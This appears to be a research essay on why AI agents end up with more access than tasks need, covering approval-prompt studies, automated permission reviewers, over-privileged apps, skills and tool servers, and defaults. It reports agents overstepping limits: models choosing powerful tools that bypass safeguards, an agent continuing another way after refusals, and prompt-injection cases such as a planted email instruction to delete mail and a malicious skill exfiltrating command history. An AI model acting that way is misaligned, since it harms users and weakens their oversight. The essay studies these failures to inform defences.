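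Fatigue within the session can explain only part of the failure, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may already have had a habit of approving commands in their own work, may not have understood these commands, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

Of the 5 harmful requests in 1,000, people would stop 0.7 at their average rate and let 4.3 through, while the reviewer would stop about 4.5. A user whose coding agent asks for approval 50 times a day would approve something harmful about once a week, while the reviewer would let something harmful through about once every seven weeks. At the 5% rate of the long sessions, people would stop only one harmful request in 20.

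The reviewer's 89% is the share of dangerous commands it blocked. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If the reviewer had the 0.4% false-alarm rate of an earlier version, it would also block about four of the 995 harmless requests.

The result also calls for caution because Anthropic makes the reviewer and published the result when announcing that the reviewer would be on by default. The announcement calls the participants professional testers, but its chart caption, which Willison transcribed, calls them "paid developers". Experienced developers would presumably understand a dangerous command better than people who test software for a living. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that none of these problems seems likely to explain all of it for this kind of command.

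### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would score 7 for severity. The second score let Anthropic set aside harm that users had requested.

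Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto ones. Then 6.3% and 2.4% would be about six and seven harmful sessions, and the two modes would be almost equally risky. Flagging rates could well differ in this way, for instance if a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic didn't report the number of flagged sessions for either mode.

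Users also chose their own mode. Manual approval may look worse than it is if people prefer it for work where mistakes are serious, such as on a live database. Auto mode could also look worse than it is, since it suits long jobs that give an agent more chances to do damage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence that the reviewer prevents harm.

### A simulated day with an assistant

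People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed the decisions of 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing plans for a trip. The tasks they had set required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included reading bank transactions to help with a budget and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

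Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions itself and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

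| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After adjustment for the actions and their order, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The gap between the own-rules group and the automated-review group was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra people only for the own-rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the original random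 sample gave a similar result.

The rules protected people so little mainly because most of them only triggered a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, they got prompts for 199 of the group's 245 excess actions and approved 133. Only 15 excess actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two excess actions and no required ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and it's reasonable to want to see each case first, but they still had to make the same decisions as everyone else.

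People who set their own rules then approved each of the seven excess actions more often than the other groups did. Selection may be part of the reason, because anyone who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. But selection doesn't seem to explain everything. Of the 35 people with their own rules, 31 were asked whether the assistant could post publicly that they were travelling, and 15 said yes. Even if the other four are counted as refusals, that is 43%, compared with 21% of those asked to approve every action. The groups are small, and Yan couldn't identify the cause. One guess is that people felt setting a rule had already dealt with the risk.

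Before the simulated day, Yan also asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle similar cases. In the own-rules group, 56 prompts concerned excess actions that the participant had earlier said an assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. This makes it hard to define excessive access as whatever the user would refuse on reflection, because it isn't obvious which answer reflects more thought. Participants gave the earlier answer about a hypothetical case and the later one in the middle of a task.

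Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, and the ratings didn't differ reliably between groups. Users with less protective rules may therefore have no reason to notice that they are less protected.

### Why people stopped 60% in one study and 14% in the other

People in both studies were asked to approve or refuse an agent's actions, but Yan's participants stopped a share more than four times as large as Anthropic's testers did. The studies differed in many ways, and neither tested the effects of these differences separately, so any explanation of the gap is an inference.

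A third case is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs of it in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players chose to take part and knew it was a test, so their results are weak evidence of how people behave on an ordinary working day. But like Anthropic's testers, they were judging commands, and they did far better.

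| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants, approving every action | Players of Wauters's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their job, as they understood it | Coding | Supervising an assistant | Spotting dangerous commands |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description | A command |
| How common bad requests were | One per session | 7 in 18 | About one in three |
| Share of bad requests stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% | About two thirds |

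The wording of a prompt probably affects whether users stop a harmful action. Yan's participants read descriptions that need no technical knowledge, such as "Read your private messages", but a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, such as "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show what the script does. In 80 reports, users had turned approvals off, so better wording could have helped only if it had persuaded them to keep approvals on.

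But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the players in Wauters's game also saw commands and missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer. People who know about commands can evidently recognise dangerous ones when they are looking for them.

Anthropic's testers weren't paying attention to the prompts because they thought their job was to code, and each prompt interrupted that. Yan told participants that their job was "to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant", so responding to prompts was their task. Real users of coding agents are closer to Anthropic's testers in this respect, since hardly anyone opens a coding agent to supervise it.

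How often bad requests appear may matter as much as the total number of prompts. In visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons between searches with targets in 1–30% of trials and searches with targets in about half. They note that making targets rarer has by itself raised the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%. Training doesn't remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners.

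The usual explanation is that people start to demand stronger evidence before they report a target, not that they become worse at telling one from a harmless object. If the same happens with approval prompts, a user who has seen 50 harmless commands could still recognise a dangerous one, but it would have to look worse before she refused it. In several earlier search experiments, the effect was stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Users of an agent get similar feedback when they approve a command and the work continues without anything breaking.

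This research applies to agents only by analogy, since reading a command isn't much like searching a picture. Even at full strength, the effect would explain only part of the gap, because it has added 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of missed targets, while Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers differed by 46 points.

The actions Anthropic's testers reviewed should have been easier to judge. A clearly dangerous command is almost always worth refusing, but a traveller might want some of the excess actions in Yan's study. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly about the trip. Excluding the phone call raises this group's blocking rate from about 60% to 68%. Anthropic's testers still did worse, so other differences between the studies must have outweighed this one. However,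 most people already have opinions about who may read their messages, which is less true of shell commands.

Nobody in either study stood to lose anything. Yan's participants had to imagine that the bank account was theirs, and Anthropic's testers worked in someone else's environment, which existed only for the study. A tester who approved a destructive command there may have judged correctly that it wouldn't harm her. The economic explanation of overgranting predicts this, and it implies that people would refuse more often when their own files are at risk. Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves makes sense only if they do much better than 14% when a request is rare and they know it matters, which the experiment didn't test.

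Finally, the automated reviewers in the two studies had different powers. Anthropic counted a command as stopped when its reviewer blocked it. Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven excess actions, and participants then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. The 53.9% figure therefore reflects what happened when a model found the problem and a person made the final decision, and isn't evidence that automated review works badly.

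Among commercial products, Claude Code's reviewer usually makes the final decision, while Kiro's asks the user when it can't decide. In a week of use inside Amazon, Kiro's reviewer asked the user about roughly 2% of the actions it checked and blocked under 1%. Those 2% are the hard cases, and users may well approve most of them. But users will see far fewer prompts than before, each more likely to deserve a refusal, which may make them more careful.

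### What developers report

Surveys can't measure how many harmful actions people stop, but they do cover developers working on their own projects. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% often did so. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools.

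Developers who reviewed code closely were not much more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that code is easier to check because developers can read it after the agent has written it and see exactly what changed, whereas they have to predict what a command will do before approving it. However, developers who routinely inspected line-by-line changes were more careful about four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands.

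Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some unmeasured habit may explain both the knowledge and the lack of review, so the gap doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little reason to hope that warnings about past incidents will solve the problem.

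The survey also helps explain what people refuse. When developers stepped in to correct an agent, 65% said it was because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. This fits the high rejection rate for plans. Base rates again complicate the comparison, because agents probably misunderstand tasks more often than they attempt destructive actions.

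These findings are based on developers' accounts of their own behaviour. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be sensible. The researchers discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had answered suspiciously quickly.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

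But 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain higher privileges. If Anthropic's testers did the same, they should have caught more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than these practitioners, who had volunteered for a study of agents and may be especially interested in permissions. Or people may look harder at requests they recognise as risky but fail to recognise many that are. A third possibility is that the practitioners overrate how careful they are.

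A refusal may not stop the harm either. One interviewee, using Codex in a mode that required approval, refused several requests. After a while, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. A prompt for a single action gives the user no way to rule out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users refuse either one. For example, a user could block one attempt to read the password file or forbid any method that needs her password.

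### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies combined real work and real stakes with a request that researchers knew to be harmful. A platform could run such a study by occasionally showing consenting users a test permission request during their ordinary sessions. The request would be for a harmful action, such as deleting a database, but the action would not run even if the user approved it.

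The platform would randomly vary three features of the prompts:

- Wording: some users would see the command, and others a plain statement of its effect.
- Frequency: some would get a prompt for nearly every action, and others only when the agent wanted to leave its sandbox.
- Reviewer: some would decide alone, some would see an automated reviewer's warning before deciding, and for some the reviewer's decision would be final.

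This makes 12 combinations. A company with millions of users would need only a modest sample. If each person saw one test prompt, about 600 users per wording would be enough to distinguish a 14% stopping rate from a 20% one with the usual 80% statistical power.

The platform would also have to count how often users refuse ordinary requests, because a user who refuses everything passes every test. In Wauters's game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

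The explanations of overgranting predict different results. If habituation is the main problem, cutting the number of prompts should help most, and any gain from new wording should fade over the following weeks as people get used to it. If people don't understand the requests, plain wording should help from the first prompt and keep helping. Wu, Wermke and colleagues propose testing similar ideas, including whether a preview of an action's effects leads to better decisions. If incentives matter most, neither fewer prompts nor plainer wording will do much, but people should reject more test prompts when the action threatens their own files than when it threatens strangers' data. The platform could also vary whose data is at risk. A defender of automated review would expect the automated reviewer to do best when its decision is final, and to block little useful work.

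Test prompts would have to be rare, because users who saw them often would expect danger and look harder for it. That would spoil the measurement, but it might protect people. Psychologists have tried adding probe trials to visual searches to reduce the low-prevalence effect. A platform could test whether the same method works for people using agents by comparing users who get frequent test prompts with users who get almost none.

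## Do users choose the excess, or do developers ask for it?

An app's developer picks the scopes on a consent screen before the user sees it. Test prompts would therefore measure how well people answer requests, but not whether the developer should have made them.

Scope creep, the growth of an app's access requests beyond what its current features need, can make business sense. Suppose a calendar app has 100,000 users, and its developer expects to add three features that each need a new scope. If each new consent screen drives away 10% of the remaining users (an invented figure), the app keeps 72,900 of them after three requests. If the developer instead requests everything at the start and the longer list drives away only 5%, the app keeps 95,000. The developer also bears little of the loss if someone steals the unused access.

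Android's update rules once gave developers a reason to request extra permissions. Felt, Chin and colleagues pointed out in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011) that phones didn't install an app's update automatically if the new version requested more permissions. A developer who had requested an extra permission from the start could avoid that interruption when a later version needed it.

Sometimes the developer has no narrower option. An internet radio app on an early Android phone might have needed only one web address, but its developer had to request access to the whole network.

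### Apps that asked for too much

Researchers call an app over-privileged if it has more permissions than it needs. To count such apps, Felt and colleagues first had to work out which permission each Android function required. Google's documentation listed this for only 78 functions. They tested a modified version of Android and found 1,259 functions that required permissions. They then compared the functions each app called with the permissions it requested.

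Their tool could fully analyse 795 apps and flagged 32.7% of them as having unnecessary permissions, or about 30% after allowing for false alarms. The excess was usually small, with 56% of the flagged apps having one unnecessary permission and 94% having four or fewer.

Many developers seem to have been confused about which permissions their apps needed. Among the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. Other developers copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Some may have requested extra permissions on purpose because of the update rule, but an app's code doesn't show why its developer requested a permission.

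Apps for Google Drive, a file storage service, requested far more access. For *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016), Harkous, Rahman and colleagues picked 100 featured Drive apps at random from the Chrome Web Store in May 2015. They connected each one to a test account, noted the scopes it requested, and worked out from its features which scopes would have been enough.

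Sixty-four of the 100 apps were over-privileged, and all 64 requested access to every file in the user's Drive. Google offered a narrower scope that would have been enough for 48 apps. With that scope, the user picks a file in a window run by Google, and the app can access only the files they open or create with it. Sixteen apps requested both this scope and full access, which made the narrower one redundant. Harkous and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was incompetence or an attempt to mislead users.

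The researchers also ran their own app store, whose 1,440 users had installed 662 Drive apps between them. For 63 of the apps in the Chrome store, some users had granted partial access and others full access, so the developers must have changed the request. When the researchers checked, 59 of the 63 requested full access.

These developers started with narrow requests and widened them later, which is some evidence against the idea that developers ask for everything at the start because they would lose customers by asking again. But they could ask new users for more without sending existing users back to a consent screen, so the wider request may have lost them few customers.

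Users had to accept all the Google Drive permissions an app requested or refuse the app. In experiments with 210 people, Harkous and colleagues tested whether better information would lead more of them to refuse. Telling people which permissions an app didn't need did not deter them. Showing them what the app could infer from their own files, such as who they worked with most, was about twice as effective at deterring them as Google's normal screen. The advertisement for the experiment had mentioned privacy, so participants were probably more cautious than typical users.

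Users share some responsibility, because many accepted access they had just learned was unnecessary. But they may have decided the app was worth having anyway, and they might have chosen less access if the screen had offered the same app with less.

Apps in Google's marketplace for its office suite also made broad requests. Two Six Technologies' *API Privacy* recorded the permissions of 987 of them and found that 21% asked to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files, and 25% asked to run when the user wasn't present. These figures don't show how many apps needed the access.

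Many websites let people sign in through an identity provider, such as Google, instead of creating a new password. Signing in this way can involve a request for the user's data. Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023), in *Everybody’s Looking for SSOmething*, found that providers make various scopes available to these websites and sometimes share more than basic details.

### Skills and tool servers

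Agents have their own add-ons, including skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, for doing a particular kind of job. The user sees the result but usually not the steps.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called "deep-work", which tracks periods of concentrated work and charts them. An agent only needs to read some local records to chart the past week. But the skill also included instructions to send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect network settings and the user's command history to send out.

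Whether a step is excessive depends on what the user asked for. Sending a report to Telegram, for example, is fine if the user requested it. SkillScope, the researchers' detection tool, therefore classifies an action as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the task would succeed without it. The tool maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, marks the suspicious ones, and generates tasks that a user might plausibly request. It then reruns those tasks without the suspicious step to see whether they still succeed.

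The researchers collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable skills. SkillScope found suspicious steps in 8,328 of these and confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312.

The true share may be lower. The researchers tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. It scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, which means it caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. Because most skills are harmless, if the same error rates held for all 68,312, about 3,900 of the 6,590 flagged skills would be false alarms and the true share would be about 4%. That estimate is too low if the harmless skills in the test were unusually hard to judge, which they may have been.

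In these cases, the user asked for a chart, and the skill's author added the excess access, whether through malice or careless instructions.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP tool servers listed on one public marketplace. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions (such as starting other programs) in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and memory functions in 25 (1%).

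These counts include servers that need the access they use. A weather server has to contact the internet, and a tool that runs tests has to start programs. The more worrying finding is that MCP servers often run directly on the user's computer with few barriers, so a server can have powers that its code never uses. The scan found no file functions in 1,949 of the servers, but any of these that run without a sandbox can probably still read the user's files if an attacker takes them over or an update changes their code. Their developers never had to request that access, because it comes with running a program on the machine.

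### Models that pick the stronger tool

Once an agent has more tools than it needs, the model decides which ones to use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had modest permissions, and the other three had broader access, made wider changes or bypassed safeguards. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent could submit the normal personnel form or write directly to the company database.

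The first call to each modest tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every modest one. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks.

Temporary failures caused most of the excess. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool in 53 tasks, but did so as its first choice in only five. It had already tried one less powerful tool in 13 of the tasks and two in the other 35.

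Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test in October on eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). They also counted every use of a powerful tool, even after all three modest tools had failed once, because each modest tool would have worked on a second try. The table shows the seven models with figures from both studies.

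| Model | Over-privileged choices, Yang | Over-privileged choices, Parkinson | Any use of a powerful tool, Parkinson | Tasks completed, Parkinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% |
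| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 76.8% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained by the original measure, but it usually chose a powerful tool in the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did, but it completed only a fifth of the tasks. It typically tried each less powerful tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. A user might prefer that to having the agent edit the company database directly, but would still have to do the job herself or tell the agent to try again.

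The two results for Llama differ widely, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single rate. The tasks were also artificial, as real tools rarely overlap so neatly, and developers have since released stronger models.

Parkinson and colleagues then tested two simple remedies: a label on each tool showing how much power it had, and an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. With both remedies, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, while its overall completion rate fell from 96.0% to 90.4%. Labels that gave a tool's response time instead of its power didn't help.

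General safety training is not a reliable substitute. When Yang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, one model's rate of choosing powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this specific problem worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

These results show how agents use unnecessary access, but not why people grant it, since a model can't use a powerful tool unless someone has made it available. This use is a problem for the test of use, which treats access as excessive only if the agent never uses it. If an agent edits the database directly when the personnel form would have worked, database access looks necessary in the log.

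### Pressure on developers

Google has tried to reduce excess permissions by warning app developers about them. It compares each Android app with others that do similar things. If the app requests a permission that very few of the others request, Google warns the developer in the Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps. Google explains in *Helping developers with permission requests* that it uses machine learning to find similar apps because the store's own categories are too crude.

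Vumetric's *Google's War on Android App Permissions, 60 Percent Successful* (2020) reproduces one of these notices, which told the developer that fewer than 3% of similar apps used the permissions in question and that unnecessary requests "can affect your app's visibility on the Play Store". In *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*, Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019) found that developers removed permissions from 59% of the apps that received warnings. They did so across app categories and for both popular and obscure apps.

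Some developers might have dropped the permissions anyway. But if most of them could drop them after an automated message, they probably hadn't needed the permissions much. By contrast, telling users about unnecessary permissions had little effect in the Drive experiment. Those users had to give up the app to avoid a permission, whereas a developer can remove the permission and keep the app.

Comparing similar apps can reveal one that requests more access than its rivals, but not a whole category that requests too much. If every PDF converter requests all of a user's files, none of them stands out. With 64 of 100 Drive apps over-privileged, a system that relies on this comparison could have missed many of them.

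Google also reviews apps that request sensitive OAuth scopes. For the widest access to Gmail or Drive, it can require an outside security assessment at the developer's expense. Unlike a notice, this gives developers a financial reason to choose a narrower scope. But the expense burdens small developers most. If an assessment cost $5,000 (an invented figure), it would come to half a cent per user for an app with a million users and $5 per user for an app with a thousand.

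A small developer who can't pay has to narrow the app or withdraw it, even if the app needs wide access. A backup tool, for example, can't work one file at a time. In a forum discussion titled *Our Android app is frozen in carbonite*, one user complained that Google's tighter security no longer "let Drive be used as, well, a drive". One complaint doesn't show how many useful apps disappeared or how many careless ones improved.

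### Cutting access to the task

Reviews and notices apply to an app as a whole, but an agent's needs change from one task to the next. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that finds the smallest set of privileges an agent needs and tries to adjust access for each task. The system is designed to sit between the agent and services such as Gmail, and it holds the user's real credentials so the agent never sees them.

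MiniScope first ranks a service's scopes by what they allow. Scope B is broader than scope A if it permits everything A permits. The names aren't a reliable guide to this. In Outlook, for example, "Mail.Read" isn't part of "Mail.ReadWrite", even though it sounds like it is.

When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope counts the different calls that each scope permits. It then selects the set of scopes that covers every call in the plan with the lowest sum of these counts.

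Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give a plan the least access overall. Suppose a plan needs two calls. Scope A covers the first and permits four calls, scope B covers the second and permits five, and scope C covers both and permits six. Choosing separately gives A and B, whose permitted calls add up to nine, while C alone permits six. Such overlaps are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 calls are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

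This way of counting treats every call as equally risky, so reading a label counts as much as deleting a message. Zhu and colleagues note that developers could weight calls differently.

MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scopes it selects that she hasn't already granted. She can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse. MiniScope then blocks any call outside what she has granted. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now needs full access to Gmail, and MiniScope prompts the user to allow or refuse that access.

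The protection then depends on whether she approves the request. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and a user who is equally inattentive would probably approve this request too. MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a scope she has already granted, so an agent with permission to read mail can read any of it.

To estimate how often MiniScope would prompt users, Zhu and colleagues had a language model invent three months of Gmail requests and simulated several kinds of user. MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user. For someone who makes ten requests a day, that is about two to six prompts. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts, but by then the agent had permanent access to everything it had needed.

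MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a task took. Failed tasks may be a bigger problem than the delay, but the evaluation didn't measure how often they occurred. If the user refuses a scope, or the agent needs another one halfway through, the agent has to find another way to do the task or give up. Real users would also answer less consistently than simulated ones.

### Dividing the responsibility

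Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to check the connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permitted 50 different calls, but narrower scopes permitting 32 would have covered all its tools. OpenAI advertised the connector as read-only, but the scopes allowed it to change and delete mail. Claude's Gmail connector requested no extra access, but Claude's Notion connector did. The companies may have changed these requests since 2025.

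This example can be broken down into parts. Let N be the number of calls a task needs, F the number permitted by the narrowest scopes that cover the app's features, R the number the developer requests and G the number the user grants. The calls counted in N are also counted in F, and those in F are also counted in R. G can include only calls counted in R. If the grant covers the task, the excess is:

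G − N = (F − N) + (R − F) − (R − G)

The first part comes from scopes that bundle calls together and from granting access once for many tasks. The second comes from the developer, and the third is whatever the user manages to refuse. Suppose a user wants a summary of today's mail, which needs, say, five calls, and she can only accept or reject the whole list. She accepts and grants 50 calls, 45 more than the task needs. Of those 45, 18 come from OpenAI's request, and the other 27 come from how Google divides its scopes and from the connector having to handle other tasks.

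In this model the user can only remove permissions from the developer's request. She has a bigger role when she sets the permissions herself. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. If its user creates an older type of token with GitHub's broad "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project she can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project.

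GitHub also offers tokens limited to one project, so here the excess is the user's choice. That choice can be reasonable, because her next task may be to fix a bug, and the one after that may involve another project. But security researchers have reported that a malicious instruction in a public project could make an agent with a broad token read its user's private projects and publish them.

Responsibility therefore depends on how the agent gets access. For apps and connectors that use OAuth, the evidence points mainly to developers, who often asked for everything when a narrower scope would have worked. With MCP servers on a user's own computer, the main cause is a design that gives every program broad powers. Users are most responsible when they create a token themselves or turn on bypass mode. In agent products, though, the developer and the platform can be the same company, as with OpenAI's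 Gmail connector, so when the developer is at fault, the platform sometimes is too.

Better records could replace this rough judgement with measured shares:

| Record | Who could keep it | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes available and scopes requested | The service, such as Google | Missing narrow scopes from excessive requests |
| Options on the consent screen and the user's choice | The service | The developer's request from the user's decision |
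| Calls made, and calls that failed for lack of permission | The service | Spare access from access that was too narrow |
| The user's instruction and the tools available at each step | The agent's maker | The task's needs from the model's preferences |

When an agent connects to another company's service, neither company has all the relevant information. Google can see which messages an agent read but not what the user asked for, and the agent's maker may not know which narrower scopes would have worked. Harkous and colleagues proposed that storage services show users which files each app had downloaded and when, which only the service can do. Researchers would need to link such records to the agent's log, and they would need users' consent because both could reveal a great deal about those users.

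Logs alone would still not show which permissions a task needed, because a model may pick a stronger tool than necessary. Researchers could test this by rerunning a sample of tasks in a test account with the narrowest scopes available. If most tasks still succeed, the original request was too broad. If they fail, the log of refused calls would show which permission was missing, and whether the service offered it separately.

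## How far do defaults move users, and do users stay with them?

When a developer reduces the permissions an app requests, every user who accepts grants less access, whether or not they read the consent screen. A safer default may not have the same effect, because users can change it, as many users of coding agents have done. The platform-design explanation therefore needs evidence on how much defaults affect what users choose, and on whether users keep the default settings.

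### Why people keep what they are given

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with defaults. Changing a setting takes effort. People also read a default as advice, because they assume whoever chose it knows what suits most users. And they tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion. A user whose assistant starts with access to her email would probably resist losing that access more than she would have pushed to get it.

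Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 results involving 73,675 people. Each compared people's choices when they had to decline an option with their choices when they had to ask for it. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. If 40% of users would turn on an automated reviewer themselves, an effect of that size would mean 67% had it when it was on by default. The results varied widely, though. Forty-six showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect.

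Sometimes only one of the two possible defaults changes much what people choose. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ-donation experiment in which 79% of people chose to donate when they had to decide with no default. Making donation the default raised that only to 82%, but making non-donation the default lowered it to 42%. An agent's maker could likewise learn users' preferences by asking them at setup with no option preselected.

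Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained raters judge how much each study's design relied on effort, advice or the sense that the default was the status quo. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but the researchers warned that few studies had varied it much. In real life it can vary a lot. People in Chile who didn't want to donate their organs once only had to tick a box, but later needed a notarised statement.

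Leaving an agent's default is usually about as easy as ticking a box. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that one keystroke moves a session from Manual to the next permission mode. Since switching is this easy, users who keep the default probably see it as Anthropic's advice or have got used to it.

### How much of the effect is real

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Published studies may exaggerate how well nudges work. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 26 academic papers with 126 trials by two teams that run nudges for American governments and keep records of all their trials. The nudges in the papers raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the teams' nudges by 1.4. In the version published in 2022, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication,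 in which striking results reach journals and the rest go unpublished.

The gap may not apply to defaults, because the comparison left them out. The teams tested default changes in only one trial. DellaVigna and Linos noted that defaults tend to have larger effects than the letters and reminders that made up most of their sample.

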